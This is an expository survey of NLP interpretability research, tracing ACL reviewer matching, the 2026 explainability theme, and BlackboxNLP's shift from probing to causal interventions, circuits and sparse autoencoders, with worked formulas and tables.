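Authors and reviewers filled in corresponding forms. A program then searched for the assignment of reviewers to papers with the most matches overall. It gave more weight to reviewers who matched a paper in several ways and kept each reviewer within a quota, normally six papers. For a probing study of Turkish language models, the ideal reviewer had chosen probing, model analysis and Turkish on the form. The program used similarity between a paper and the reviewer's earlier papers only as a last resort.

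Matching reviewers to papers by contribution type was especially useful for interpretability, because many interpretability papers were in other tracks. Under the older system, a paper explaining how a question-answering model finds its answers would go to question-answering specialists, who might judge it mainly on accuracy. Under the new system, the organisers could look for a reviewer who also wanted to read model analysis. They first planned a single category for linguistic analysis of models or data, but the final form listed "model analysis & interpretability" separately. ACL Rolling Review still offers that contribution type in every area.

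At ACL 2023, about 83% of reviews came from reviewers who matched the paper's subject, and 85% from reviewers who matched its type of contribution. In a survey after the conference, 85.5% of respondents rated the matching positively, though 28.4% reported some mismatch in topic. Only about one in nine reviewers responded, so the results may not be representative. The survey also cannot show whether papers on circuits, which had no keyword of their own, got reviewers who understood circuits.

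Some tracks had become as large as a whole conference, and many papers fitted more than one. After ACL 2020, Chai and her co-chairs had suggested the more radical solution of abolishing tracks and choosing reviewers for every paper from the full pool, but ACL kept its tracks.

### The 2026 theme on explainability

ACL 2026 added a special theme track, "Explainability of NLP Models", to its regular areas. In the preface to *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), the programme chairs define explainability as a set of methods for making the internal mechanisms of complex models transparent and understandable to people. They connect it with trust, fairness and the ability to find errors, particularly in healthcare, finance and law.

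Their suggested questions are broader than this definition:

- How should methods of explanation change for different model designs?
- How can researchers measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, as opposed to merely plausible to a person?
- Can explanations reveal that a model is making a biased prediction?
- Can they help find and fix errors in training data?
- Are there directions or "knobs" inside a model that control behaviour, such as declining to answer an unanswerable question?

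Only the last question is directly about internal mechanisms, and it came with a further question about designing models that are easier to interpret from the start. Work on steering models by changing their internal states would have fit the theme, as would a study of whether doctors understand a highlighted sentence. The theme was also open to surveys and position papers. The conference planned a panel discussion on explainability and a keynote by Tania Lombrozo, a Princeton psychologist who studies why people seek explanations.

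The theme received 124 submissions. The programme chairs accepted 29 for the main conference (23.4%) and 27 for Findings (21.8%), somewhat above the rates of 18.9% and 17.8% for all submissions to the relevant ARR cycles. The 2026 result may have little to do with explainability, because earlier themes on quite different subjects also had higher acceptance rates than average. In 2020, ACL accepted 36.9% of papers in its theme track, on the history and direction of NLP, against 25.2% overall. In 2023, it accepted direct submissions to the theme "Reality Check" at above-average rates for both the main conference and Findings.

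The count of 29 papers also does not show how much interpretability research ACL published that year, because the regular I&A area stayed open. Some of that area's keywords, such as explanation faithfulness, overlapped with the theme, but each paper could be in only the theme or the regular area. The preface gives no separate figures for the I&A area, so it does not show whether the theme attracted new papers or took them from the regular area.

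## What BlackboxNLP published from 2018 to 2021

Alishahi and colleagues saw four main themes at the first workshop: manipulating a network's inputs, decoding information from its internal states, making network designs more explainable, and testing networks on simplified or formal languages. Most of the networks studied were recurrent, and the organisers describe only two submissions that analysed a transformer's internal workings.

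### Manipulating inputs

If a network performs worse when part of its input is removed, it was probably relying on that part. Søgaard and colleagues applied this idea to dependency parsers, programs that link each word in a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on. They found that neural parsers handled missing punctuation less well than the previous generation of parsers.

Other researchers built test sentences around a single rule of grammar. Jumelet and Hupkes studied the word "any", which fits in "I did not eat any cookies" but not in "I ate any cookies". Their recurrent language model detected the contexts that allow "any", but less reliably when "any" was far from the word that permits it, such as "not".

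Wang and colleagues introduced GLUE, a broader benchmark made up of several language-understanding tasks. It came with hand-annotated examples of many linguistic phenomena, so researchers could see which ones a system handled badly.

### Decoding grammatical number and then changing it

The first winner of the best paper award, by Giulianelli and colleagues, belongs to the second theme. They used probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to read grammatical number from a two-layer LSTM, and also asked whether the LSTM stored number in the same form throughout the sentence.

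To find out, they tested the probe for each word position at all the other positions. Probes trained at the subject or the verb did poorly elsewhere, while probes trained on the words in between worked about equally well on all of those words. The LSTM therefore seemed to represent the number in at least two ways, one around the subject and a more stable one for carrying it to the verb.

In sentences where the LSTM went on to choose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened at that point:

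1. They let the LSTM read the sentence up to the subject and stopped it.
2. They applied four probes, one each for the hidden state and the memory cell of both layers.
3. They compared each probe's prediction with the correct number and computed how the error would change with the LSTM's state.
4. They moved the state a small step in the direction that reduced the error, then let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence normally.

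The update is

h′ = h − η ∂E/∂h

where h is the state, E is the probe's error and η is the step size, which they set to 0.5 after some experimentation. The formula is easier to follow for a simple probe that multiplies the state by a list of weights w and converts the result into a probability p that the verb is plural. Let y be 1 if the correct answer is plural and 0 if it is singular. With the usual error measure for such a probe (cross-entropy), the update becomes

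h′ = h + η (y − p) w

Suppose the LSTM has just read "The keys" and the probe gives plural a probability of 0.3. The state then moves towards plural by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 times w. With a probability of 0.99, it would move by 0.005 times w, so the correction is large only when the probe's prediction is badly wrong.

One example begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". Before the intervention, the LSTM scored the wrong verb, "suggest", slightly higher than "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75, where higher is better). The intervention mostly made the wrong verb less likely, lowering its score to −6.44, while the score for "suggests" barely changed, to −5.69.

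The table shows the effect on the whole agreement test. The numbers of correct sentences are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Test sentences | Total | Correct without intervention | Correct with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 41 | 32 (78.1%) | 35 (85.4%) |
| Nonsense | 369 | 261 (70.7%) | 279 (75.6%) |

The increase of 7.3 percentage points on natural sentences amounts to three more correct sentences. The 18 additional correct nonsense sentences are better evidence, although all the nonsense sentences are variants of the same 41 originals. The intervention also had lasting effects inside the network, as probes remained more accurate on later words even when they used parts of the LSTM that it had not changed directly.

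This was already a causal intervention, though the new state came from a probe's error, whereas in activation patching it comes from a second run of the model. The result showed that the probes had found something the LSTM used, because changing an accidental pattern should not have systematically improved the choice of verb. The method did not produce a better language model for practical use, since the researchers had to supply the correct grammatical number for every sentence.

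Contrary to Belinkov and Glass's objection, Giulianelli and colleagues did check the model's predictions in general. They compared how well the LSTM predicted a small corpus with and without the intervention and found no strong differences. But they gave figures for only one sentence, so the check does not rule out side effects.

### Untrained networks can also do well on probes

Another paper at the first workshop, Zhang and Bowman's *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), raised a problem for probing in general. Zhang and Bowman compared LSTMs trained to predict the next word, translate, predict neighbouring sentences or reproduce the input. They drew all the training text from the same sources and kept the network designs similar. They also included an untrained LSTM with random weights.

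They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 possible tags. They also trained probes to predict its "supertag", which describes how the word combines with the words around it, from 1,327 possible tags. The simplest comparison was a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag. The table below shows accuracy in per cent, using the best LSTM layer in each case. "1%" means that the probe was trained on one hundredth of the labelled sentences, or about 500.

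| Source of the prediction | Part of speech, all data | Part of speech, 1% | Supertag, all data | Supertag, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Best trained LSTM | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained LSTM improved on the lookup table by 3.9 points for parts of speech and 13.8 for supertags, more than half of the best network's gains of 7.1 and 21.5. It also beat some trained networks, including an LSTM trained on a million examples to predict neighbouring sentences, which reached 88.6% on parts of speech.

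An untrained LSTM has learned no grammar, but its state still mixes each word with the words around it. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe learned to recognise these neighbours and memorised which tags went with which combinations. They tested this by training probes to identify a nearby word, and the probes did better on the untrained LSTM than on any trained one. Memorisation also explains why the untrained LSTM did no better than the lookup table when the probe had few training examples.

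A probe accuracy of 94% is therefore not evidence that a network has learned parts of speech. The difference in accuracy between trained and untrained networks is better evidence. The best trained LSTMs predicted tags better than the untrained one but identified neighbouring words less accurately, so memorised neighbours can't explain their advantage in tagging. Zhang and Bowman concluded that these networks had learned syntactic information.

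Giulianelli and colleagues did not report results for an untrained LSTM, so their probe accuracies alone are open to the same doubt, but their intervention addresses it well.

In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2018) also used probes to study an LSTM they had trained to predict word endings in Basque. The probes could recover much of the information needed for the right ending even when the network predicted a wrong one. The network's accuracy on verb agreement was well below earlier results for English. Alishahi and colleagues point out that this may mean popular network designs suit English better than other languages, though other explanations are possible.

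### Explainable designs and artificial languages

Papers on the third theme tried to build more of the explanation into the network. Stahlberg and colleagues trained a translation system to produce each translation along with a record of which source words corresponded to which target words. Tutek and Šnajder designed an attention mechanism for sentiment analysis that builds its representation of a sentence in steps, which makes it easier to see how a negation reverses the meaning.

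A readable component is useful only if the network relies on it. Hao and colleagues studied networks with an external stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one out. A stack suits nested structures such as brackets, and its contents are easy to display. But an LSTM controlling the stack made little use of it, while a simpler controller with less memory of its own used it more.

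For the fourth theme, researchers trained networks on artificial languages whose rules they knew completely. Two groups used bracket languages, in which every opening bracket needs a closing one. Recurrent networks handled short strings but did poorly on strings longer than those in their training data. Loula and colleagues used SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. They found that LSTMs did not learn systematic rules for combining the parts of a command.

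Failure on such a task is more informative than success. According to Alishahi and colleagues, a network that cannot learn a pattern from plenty of artificial data is unlikely to learn it from natural text. A network that learns the artificial pattern may still fail on natural text, where the examples that reveal the correct rule can be rare.

In a 2021 workshop paper, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov tested whether improvements on SCAN carry over to translation. They modified a transformer so that it did much better on SCAN, then trained it to translate real languages. According to their abstract, the changes brought no direct benefit when there was plenty of training data. When data was scarce, general modifications improved the standard translation score by up to 13.1%.

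### What the organisers found missing

After the first workshop, Alishahi and colleagues saw no agreement on how to evaluate analysis methods. Some researchers judged methods by whether the results looked plausible and matched what they already believed. The organisers thought this was a reasonable first step, but that the field needed more rigorous quantitative tests to make measurable progress and win acceptance in mainstream NLP.

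Asking people to rate explanations did not show whether a classifier had used the words that an explanation marked as important. Wallace and colleagues, for example, proposed a new way to score the importance of each word in a classifier's decision. These scores matched human perception better than scores based on the classifier's usual confidence. That makes the explanations more convincing to people, but the classifier may still have reached a sensible answer for a different reason.

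The organisers also wanted more neuroscientists to take part, as well as more common datasets and shared tasks, in which teams try their methods on the same problem. Some datasets for subject-verb agreement were already popular, but the workshop did not run its shared task on circuits until 2025.

### BERT's attention heads

Google researchers released BERT in October 2018, too late for papers at the first workshop to study it. BERT is a transformer trained on 3.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text, mainly by filling in missing words. It did very well on many NLP tasks and soon became the model studied most often at the workshop. Eight of the 31 archival papers in the 2020 programme have BERT or a variant in their titles, as do eight of the 43 in the 2021 proceedings. Many other papers tested BERT without naming it in their titles.

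In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 attention heads in the smaller standard version of BERT. For each word in a text, a head assigns weights to all the words in the text. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each word. Clark and colleagues treated every head as a ready-made parser, checking whether the other word to which it gave the highest weight was the one linguists would connect to the given word. The method needed no training, so no probe could have learned the task.

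They compared the best head for each relation with the best fixed rule, such as "always choose the next word".

| Relation | Example | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun | "the" to "dog" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to verb | "cat" to "chases" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to verb | "was" to "chased" | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | "kitchen" to "table" | 70.4% | 70.2% |
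| Subject to verb | "dog" to "chases" | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations, using one head | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads were highly specialised, even though nobody had trained BERT on grammatical relations. But the high scores have to be compared with the last column, because a head that links nouns to the nouns they modify does no better than choosing the next word. The relation between subject and verb, which is needed for verb agreement, was also one of the weaker results.

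Clark and colleagues measured what the heads captured together by training a probe that combined the attention weights with information about the words themselves. It found the correct grammatical connection for 77% of words. The same kind of probe reached only 30% on a BERT whose weights were random except for its word and position vectors, and a probe without attention weights reached 58%. These controls make it unlikely that the probe had learned to parse by itself.

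Much of BERT's attention had nothing to do with grammar. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of it went to a separator, a marker that shows where a piece of text ends. Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to the separator when their usual function does not apply. For example, the head that connects objects to verbs mostly attended to the separator when the current word was not a noun. They also found that small changes in attention to the separator had little effect on BERT's output, so a large attention weight does not mean that a word matters to the output.

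Clark and colleagues were asking what BERT had learned, and did not switch off the specialised heads to see whether the model needed them. They argued that finding a head that tracks a grammatical relation is important even if the model does not always use that head. Other researchers found in 2019 that they could remove many heads from transformers with little loss of performance.

### Attention or saliency

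Other researchers did use attention to explain individual predictions, a practice that was disputed by 2019. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights often disagreed with other measures of a word's importance, and that quite different weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that these findings did not rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed tests for when it could be one.

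In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) thought that the debate had overlooked a simpler solution, saliency methods. Most participants wanted to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. Saliency methods were designed for this, so Bastings and Filippova saw no good reason to use attention instead.

One such method removes a word and measures the change. If f(x) is the model's score for a particular output and x_i is the vector for word i, the importance of that word is

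s_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i set to zero)

For "The keys to the cabinet", f could be the score for "are". If it falls sharply without "keys", that word was important. A faster method uses the gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in the word's vector:

s_i = ∇f(x)_i · x_i

Both methods account for the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe only one step. By that step, the state at the position of "cabinet" may already contain information about "keys", so a high weight on that position does not show which word mattered. Attention weights are easy to extract, but Bastings and Filippova note that a gradient takes only one line of code and one extra pass through the network.

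Their argument depends on the purpose of the explanation. They accept that studying what attention heads do is worthwhile, so their argument does not rule out work like that of Clark and colleagues. They also accept that attention may help other kinds of users. They acknowledge problems with saliency too. Removing a word may produce a sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the model's score may drop for that reason. Even accurate importance scores for every word do not explain how the model combined the words.

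Two papers in the 2021 proceedings of BlackboxNLP complicate the case for saliency. Stevens and Su found that attention weights were better than gradient-based saliency at identifying the words people considered important in a sentence-editing task. This does not refute Bastings and Filippova, who cared more about whether explanations were faithful to the model than whether they agreed with people. Sinha and colleagues challenged saliency more directly. They changed fewer than 10% of the words in a text, on average, while keeping its meaning similar and the model's prediction the same, and the similarity between the old and new importance rankings fell by more than 20%.

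### Harder tests for probes in 2021

The doubt Zhang and Bowman had raised was still unresolved in 2021. In *Test Harder than You Train*, from that year's BlackboxNLP proceedings, Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed training a probe on easy examples and testing it on harder ones. For instance, a probe could learn to label grammatical relations between nearby words and then be tested on words that are far apart. If it had only learned shortcuts that work for easy cases, it should do much worse on the hard ones.

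"Test Harder than You Train: Probing with Extrapolation Splits" (2021) trains probes on easier examples and tests them on harder ones. It compares several definitions of "hard" on part-of-speech tagging and the labelling of grammatical relations. Definitions based on the distance between words and on certain statistical measures produced the clearest differences from an ordinary test. The method tests the probe more strictly, but a drop in accuracy could come from either the probe or the model, which may itself represent distant relations less clearly.

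Results for BERT were also less general than many researchers had assumed. Fayyaz and colleagues probed two related models, ELECTRA and XLNet, and found that linguistic information tended to be in the deeper layers of ELECTRA but in the earlier layers of XLNet. At the 2020 workshop, McCoy, Min and Linzen reported that even BERT models with the same design and similar test scores varied widely in how well they generalised.

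A few researchers continued to combine probes with interventions, as Giulianelli and colleagues had done. Wisniewski and colleagues studied how a French-to-English translation system transfers gender. They found information about gender at every word position in both the encoder and the decoder, and concluded that the system transfers it through several paths. Changing the information in one place may therefore have little effect, even if the system normally uses it.

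## The move towards causal interventions and circuits since 2022

Up to 2023, about one in six archival papers at BlackboxNLP had a form of the word "probe" in its title, and almost none named an intervention, a circuit or a sparse autoencoder. In 2024 and 2025 the proportions were roughly reversed. Titles are a crude measure, and researchers' methods changed more gradually than their terminology.

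### What the titles show

The counts below come from the tables of contents of the proceedings from BlackboxNLP (2021) to BlackboxNLP (2025). A title counts as "probing" if it contains any form of "probe". It counts under "interventions and circuits" if it mentions interventions, steering, model editing, circuits, sparse autoencoders, or any word beginning with "mechanis-". The last two columns count titles that name BERT or one of its variants and titles that contain "LLM" or "large language model", respectively. A title can count in several columns.

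| Year | Archival papers | Probing | Interventions and circuits | BERT | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 43 | 6 (14%) | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 (22%) | 1 (3%) | 2 | 0 |
| 2023 | 29 | 4 (14%) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2024 | 35 | 1 (3%) | 5 (14%) | 0 | 12 |
| 2025 | 28 | 0 | 9 (32%) | 1 | 13 |

The 2025 row leaves out four shared-task papers. All four titles mention circuits, but the organisers had set that subject. The table starts in 2021, so it does not show whether probing was even more common before then.

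The drop in probing titles is too large to be a likely accident. If the 19 probing titles were scattered at random over the 172 papers, one or none would land in the last two volumes about once in 800 tries. (This slightly overstates the case, because the split between 2023 and 2024 was chosen after seeing the counts.)

The rise in interventions depends more on the counting rule. Under the stricter rule, the count for the 2023 volume is zero, yet that volume includes *Memory Injections*, *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, and a paper on "identifying and adapting" the components responsible for gender bias. A looser rule that also accepts causal methods, injections, adapted components and manipulated neurons gives 0, 2, 3, 5 and 10 papers for the five years. On that count, interventions rose steadily from 2022, with no sudden change in 2024.

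Titles are also an unreliable guide to who used probes. Some authors use "probing" to mean testing in general, as in Aina and Linzen's 2021 paper on "probing syntactic uncertainty", which studied text that a model generated. Other authors train probes without mentioning them in the title. Only one title in BlackboxNLP (2024) contains the word "probing", but four abstracts describe it. In one of these, a probe estimates from a model's internal states whether the model is about to give a false answer, with an average accuracy of 84%.

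The same abstracts show more interventions than the titles do. At least nine of the 35 abstracts describe measuring or estimating the effect of changing a model's internal states or components. Only two of those nine papers are among the five whose titles are counted in the table. The other three are two papers on sparse autoencoders and Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the field.

Probing was still a topic at the 2025 workshop, where three of the 26 non-archival abstracts had it in their titles, compared with four that had interventions, circuits or mechanisms. The zero in the table is therefore partly due to chance.

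### The programme changed before the proceedings did

New subjects appeared first in the workshop's invited talks. In 2022, when titles about probing were most common, two of the three invited speakers talked about mechanisms and model editing, according to BlackboxNLP (2022). Catherine Olsson of Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated sequences. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, they make the model predict B. Olsson had causal evidence in small attention-only models that these heads produce much of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt, but only correlational evidence in larger models. David Bau explained how to change individual facts stored in a language model by finding the weights that store them and editing those weights.

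The subject appeared next in non-archival abstracts. Three of the 18 in the 2023 programme mentioned circuits, model editing or mechanistic interpretation in their titles, when no archival title did. Abstracts can present unfinished work, so one would expect a new subject to appear there a year or so earlier than in archival papers.

The organisers' lists of topics changed over the same period. In the 2022 preface, they invited "probing methods for testing whether models have acquired or represent certain linguistic properties" and did not mention mechanistic interpretability. The term first appears in the preface to BlackboxNLP (2023), as "mechanistic interpretability and reverse engineering of neural computations", in a list that also includes probing.

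The 2025 BlackboxNLP call includes mechanistic interpretability and keeps the sentence on probing from earlier calls. In the preface to that year's proceedings, the organisers added the evaluation of steering techniques and the study of how language models reason.

In their 2026 call, the BlackboxNLP organisers replaced the word "probing" with "testing if interpretable information can be decoded from internal representations", which describes what a probe does. Alishahi and colleagues used a similar phrase for the first workshop, "whether interpretable knowledge can be decoded from intermediate representations". The organisers also removed the item on saliency, attribution and written explanations, and added one on turning interpretability findings into practical solutions.

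### A linear map of a board game

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, was one of eight contributed talks in 2023 and appears in the *Proceedings of the 6th BlackboxNLP Workshop*. They trained probes and then used the results to intervene on the model. The paper is instructive for this period, although it is not counted in either column of the table.

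They studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules, and the network learned to predict a legal next move. Keeping track of which discs are where would help it do this reliably.

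Li and colleagues had found that a probe could recover the board from the network's internal states, but only if the probe was a small nonlinear network. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, got the contents of only about three quarters of the squares right. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose above 99% in the later layers.

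A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let s be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc's colour is then

c = s × t

with 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose a linear probe tries to compute the colour as a·s + b·t + k, with a positive result meaning black. Black discs occur when s and t are both 1 or both −1, so a + b + k and −a − b + k must both be positive. Adding them gives 2k > 0. White discs occur when s and t differ, and the same addition gives 2k < 0. No choice of a, b and k satisfies both. A network could therefore store whose disc it is and whose turn it is in the simplest possible form, and a linear probe for colour would still fail.

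Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network used this representation. For each square, the probe supplies a direction v in the internal state that separates "mine" from "theirs". They added a multiple of it,

h′ = h + α v

to make the network treat an opponent's disc as belonging to the player about to move. They then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the edited board. They mostly were, about as often as with the more complicated intervention that Li and colleagues had used, which adjusted the state step by step until the nonlinear probe changed its answer. The test cases included boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have been recalling similar games from its training data.

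Giulianelli and colleagues combined a probe with an intervention in 2018, but they had to recompute the correction from the probe's error for every sentence. Here, a fixed direction for each square was enough, which is a stronger claim about how the network represents the board and is easier to disprove.

Othello is easier to study than language, however, because its rules determine the correct board after every move. Researchers therefore know what to look for and can check every answer. There is no such record of what a language model should represent while reading a novel. At the 2024 workshop, Csordás and colleagues also showed that linear representations aren't universal. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence, and the smallest ones distinguished positions by the size of the numbers in their state instead of by direction.

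### Attribution patching

Activation patching, which swaps a stored value from one run of a model into another, is slow because each component needs its own run. Finding which connections between components, or edges, matter takes much longer, since even GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers, has about 32,000 of them.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2024), Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy estimate the effect of patching every edge with just two forward passes, in which the model processes a prompt, and one backward pass, which computes gradients. Let D be the measure of the model's output, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is". Let e_clean be the value that an edge carries on the clean prompt ("The keys to the cabinet") and e_corr its value on the corrupted one ("The key to the cabinet"). If D changes in a nearly straight line as the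 edge's value changes, then

D(e_corr) ≈ D(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∇D

where ∇D is the gradient of D with respect to the edge's value, measured on the clean run. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. The importance of the edge is the size of the estimated change:

score = |(e_corr − e_clean) · ∇D|

Suppose D is 3 on the clean prompt, and an edge carries the two numbers (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted prompt. If the gradient is (1.5, 0.4), the estimated change is −2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.4 = −3. Patching the corrupted value into the clean run should therefore lower D to about 0, so the edge matters a great deal.

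The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the value on every edge.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store those values too.
3. Compute the gradient of D for all edges at once with a backward pass through the clean run.
4. Score every edge, remove those with the lowest scores and keep the rest as the circuit.

Syed and colleagues compared the result with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out largely by hand. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the known circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Averaged over the tasks, their method had a higher AUC than existing methods, including a slower one based on actual patching.

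Attribution patching can beat the slower method it approximates because it scores every edge on the intact model. The slower method tests edges one after another and removes them as it goes, so an early mistake affects later decisions. The comparison also assumes that the hand-made circuits are right, so a method that finds an edge wrongly missing from them gets a lower score.

The approximation fails when the output does not change linearly with the input. An attention head that already gives nearly all its weight to "keys" hardly reacts to a small change, so its gradient is close to zero, even though replacing its whole input might shift its attention to another word. The approximation also fails if D is the distance between the model's predictions and its clean predictions. That distance is at its minimum on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero. It is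 therefore sensible to check the highest-scoring edges by actually patching them, which takes little compute once most of the 32,000 edges have been eliminated.

### What interventions found in 2024

Other papers in the same volume used interventions to describe individual parts of a model. Tigges and colleagues found a direction that represents sentiment, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Removing it throughout the text cut a model's accuracy at classifying film reviews from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing it only at the commas cut accuracy to 82%, nearly half the full effect. Commas have no sentiment, so the model had apparently stored a summary of the preceding words there. A probe could have found sentiment at the commas, but the intervention also measured how much the model relied on it.

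McDougall and colleagues analysed one attention head in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head makes the word less likely. They call this behaviour copy suppression, and it accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model.

Copy suppression also helps explain why a component can look unimportant when researchers remove it, which is a reason to distrust low patching scores. If they disable a head that copies words too strongly, the suppressing head has nothing left to suppress, and the output changes less than expected. This effect is called self-repair, and copy suppression accounted for 39% of it in one narrow task.

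Janiak and colleagues raised a related problem with a popular shortcut, which estimates a component's effect from what it adds directly to the output scores. In a four-layer transformer, they found heads that consistently erase what earlier heads wrote. The shortcut still attributes an effect to the earlier heads, even though that effect never reaches the output. Mechanistic methods can evidently mislead in much the same way as probes, by detecting information that the model later discards.

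### From features to privacy in 2025

In the *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025), Frikha and colleagues used several of these methods in PrivacyScalpel, a system designed to stop language models from repeating personal details memorised from their training data. It does not require retraining the model. They tested it on the open models Gemma2-2B and Llama2-7B, both fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron.

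They start with probes, which they use to find the layers that contain the most information about personal details. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the internal states h. The type they use, called k-sparse, allows only k features to be active at once. In its usual form it computes

z = TopK(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b so that ĥ is as close as possible to h.

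Suppose k is 2, and on one word feature 12 has the value 4 and feature 845 has the value 1.5. The reconstructed state is 4 times the direction for feature 12, plus 1.5 times the direction for feature 845, plus the constant b_d. If feature 12 is active mainly around email addresses, an intervention can set it to zero and leave feature 845 unchanged. Frikha and colleagues remove such features and also steer the model by adding a vector that pushes its state away from private information.

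The share of email addresses that leaked fell from 5.15% to 0.0%, while the model kept more than 99.4% of its performance on other tasks. Intervening on individual neurons gave a worse trade-off, presumably because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The drop is good evidence that the features affect the leaks, but weaker evidence that the addresses are safe, because the model's original weights still contain them. Somebody with access to the weights could switch the intervention off, and a different kind of prompt might get around it.

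PrivacyScalpel counts as an intervention paper in the table, although its first stage is probing. In recent work, researchers often use a probe to decide where to look and then an intervention to test whether what they found affects the model's behavior.

The same volume contains several studies of how well the new methods work. Gulko and colleagues built a benchmark that uses pairs of contrasting stories to evaluate sparse autoencoders, without needing a second language model to judge the features. Takahashi and colleagues found that editing a single fact in a model was more likely to change unrelated facts when the model connected the edited subject with many other things. Feldhus and Kopf surveyed methods for describing neurons and features in ordinary words and found a growing demand for causal tests of those descriptions.

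### Linguistic and behavioural studies remain

Much of the 2025 volume would have fitted the first workshop. At least six of its 28 full papers study only inputs and outputs:

- Dang and colleagues tested whether language models notice that a plural pronoun could refer to different groups. The models struggled unless told to look for the ambiguity.
- Ozeki and colleagues tested reasoning about obligation and permission, and found inconsistencies and biases like those in psychological studies of people.
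- Funakura and colleagues used a theorem prover to check programs that translate sentences into logic. Programs with good scores on the standard measure often produced formulas with a different meaning.
- Jeong and colleagues found that language models used as judges are more biased when they compare two answers than when they rate each separately.
- Rakotonirina and colleagues studied nonsensical prompts that make models respond predictably, and found that the last word has a strong influence.
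- Parfenova and colleagues simulated 7,500 group discussions between models, whose wording and opinions converged.

The three papers with a talk slot in 2025 were also mixed. One presented software for finding circuits, one compared how models represent different languages, and the third was the behavioural study by Ozeki and colleagues.

Researchers have continued to study grammar even where their methods have changed. Jumelet and Hupkes studied the word "any" at the first workshop, and DeCarlo and colleagues returned to words of that type in 2023 with large language models. The same year, Sophie Hao and Tal Linzen returned to verb agreement in a Findings paper that they presented at the workshop. They intervened on BERT's internal states and showed that it uses a linear representation of the subject's number to choose the verb form.

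In 2024 Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi gave models sentences with several clues to a person's gender, such as "she" used twice or more, and used a variant of activation patching to find which clue determined the next pronoun. BERT relied mostly on the first clue and GPT-2 on the last. In 2025 Arnold and Gröbner studied phrases beginning with "with", which can describe an action ("ate the pizza with a fork") or a thing ("ate the pizza with olives"). By rescaling the output of a single attention head in Gemma-2, they made the reading that describes a thing slightly more common than the other.

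### Why the contents moved

Dissatisfaction with probes, the explanation closest to the research itself, explains why researchers would want something else but not why the change came when it did. Zhang and Bowman had already shown in 2018 how well a probe can do on an untrained network, yet titles about probing were most common four years later.

The timing fits the arrival of large language models better. No archival title contained that term in 2021 or 2022, but four did in 2023 and 12 in 2024. Most of these models are decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict the next word. This suits interventions because each prompt ends in one prediction, and researchers can compare its score before and after a change. Large models also do things that people want to prevent, such as leaking private data or obeying harmful requests. A method that changes behaviour is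 more useful for preventing these than a method that only detects information.

Intervention papers are not especially likely to mention large language models in their titles, though this explanation predicts that they should be. In 2024 and 2025, five of the 14 intervention titles do, compared with 20 of the other 49. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because some of the 14 papers study such models without using the term in their titles, as Arnold and Gröbner do. The general switch to larger models probably made interventions more attractive without determining who used them.

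Better tools made this research easier. In 2024 Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, which provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, because training a full set was too expensive for most researchers outside industry. In 2025 Hanna and colleagues released Circuit-Tracer, a program that finds circuits made of features and lets users intervene on them. It was tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Five of the 14 intervention titles in the table from 2024 and 2025 belong to papers about building, speeding up or evaluating methods for circuits and sparse autoencoders, so part of the rise reflects researchers developing the methods. A corresponding rise in findings about language may come later or not at all.

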